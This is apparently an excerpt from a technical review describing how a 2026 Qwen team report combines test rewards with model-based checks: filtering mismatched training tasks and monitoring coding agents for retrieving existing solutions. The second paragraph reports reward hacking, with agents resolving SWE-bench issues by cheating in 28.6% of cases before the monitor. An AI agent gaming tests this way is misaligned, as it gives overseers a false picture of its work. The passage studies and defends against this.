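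Another way to combine the signals is to keep tests as the reward and use models to check the tests and the agent's behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes this approach. One model explores each training task and removes those with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. In the version with the best balance of errors, human reviewers agreed that 76% of the tasks the model accepted were well matched, and the model accepted 87% of the tasks that reviewers judged well matched. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results than training without the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

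A second check monitors how the agent reached its patch. In the team's training data, rollouts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. A test reward therefore encourages retrieval, as would a scorer trained on the same test results. With both checks in place, the share of issues the agent resolved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6% across three versions of SWE-bench, while the share it resolved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If these two shares add up to the ordinary resolve rate, that rate fell from about 69% to 61% despite the rise in honest fixes.
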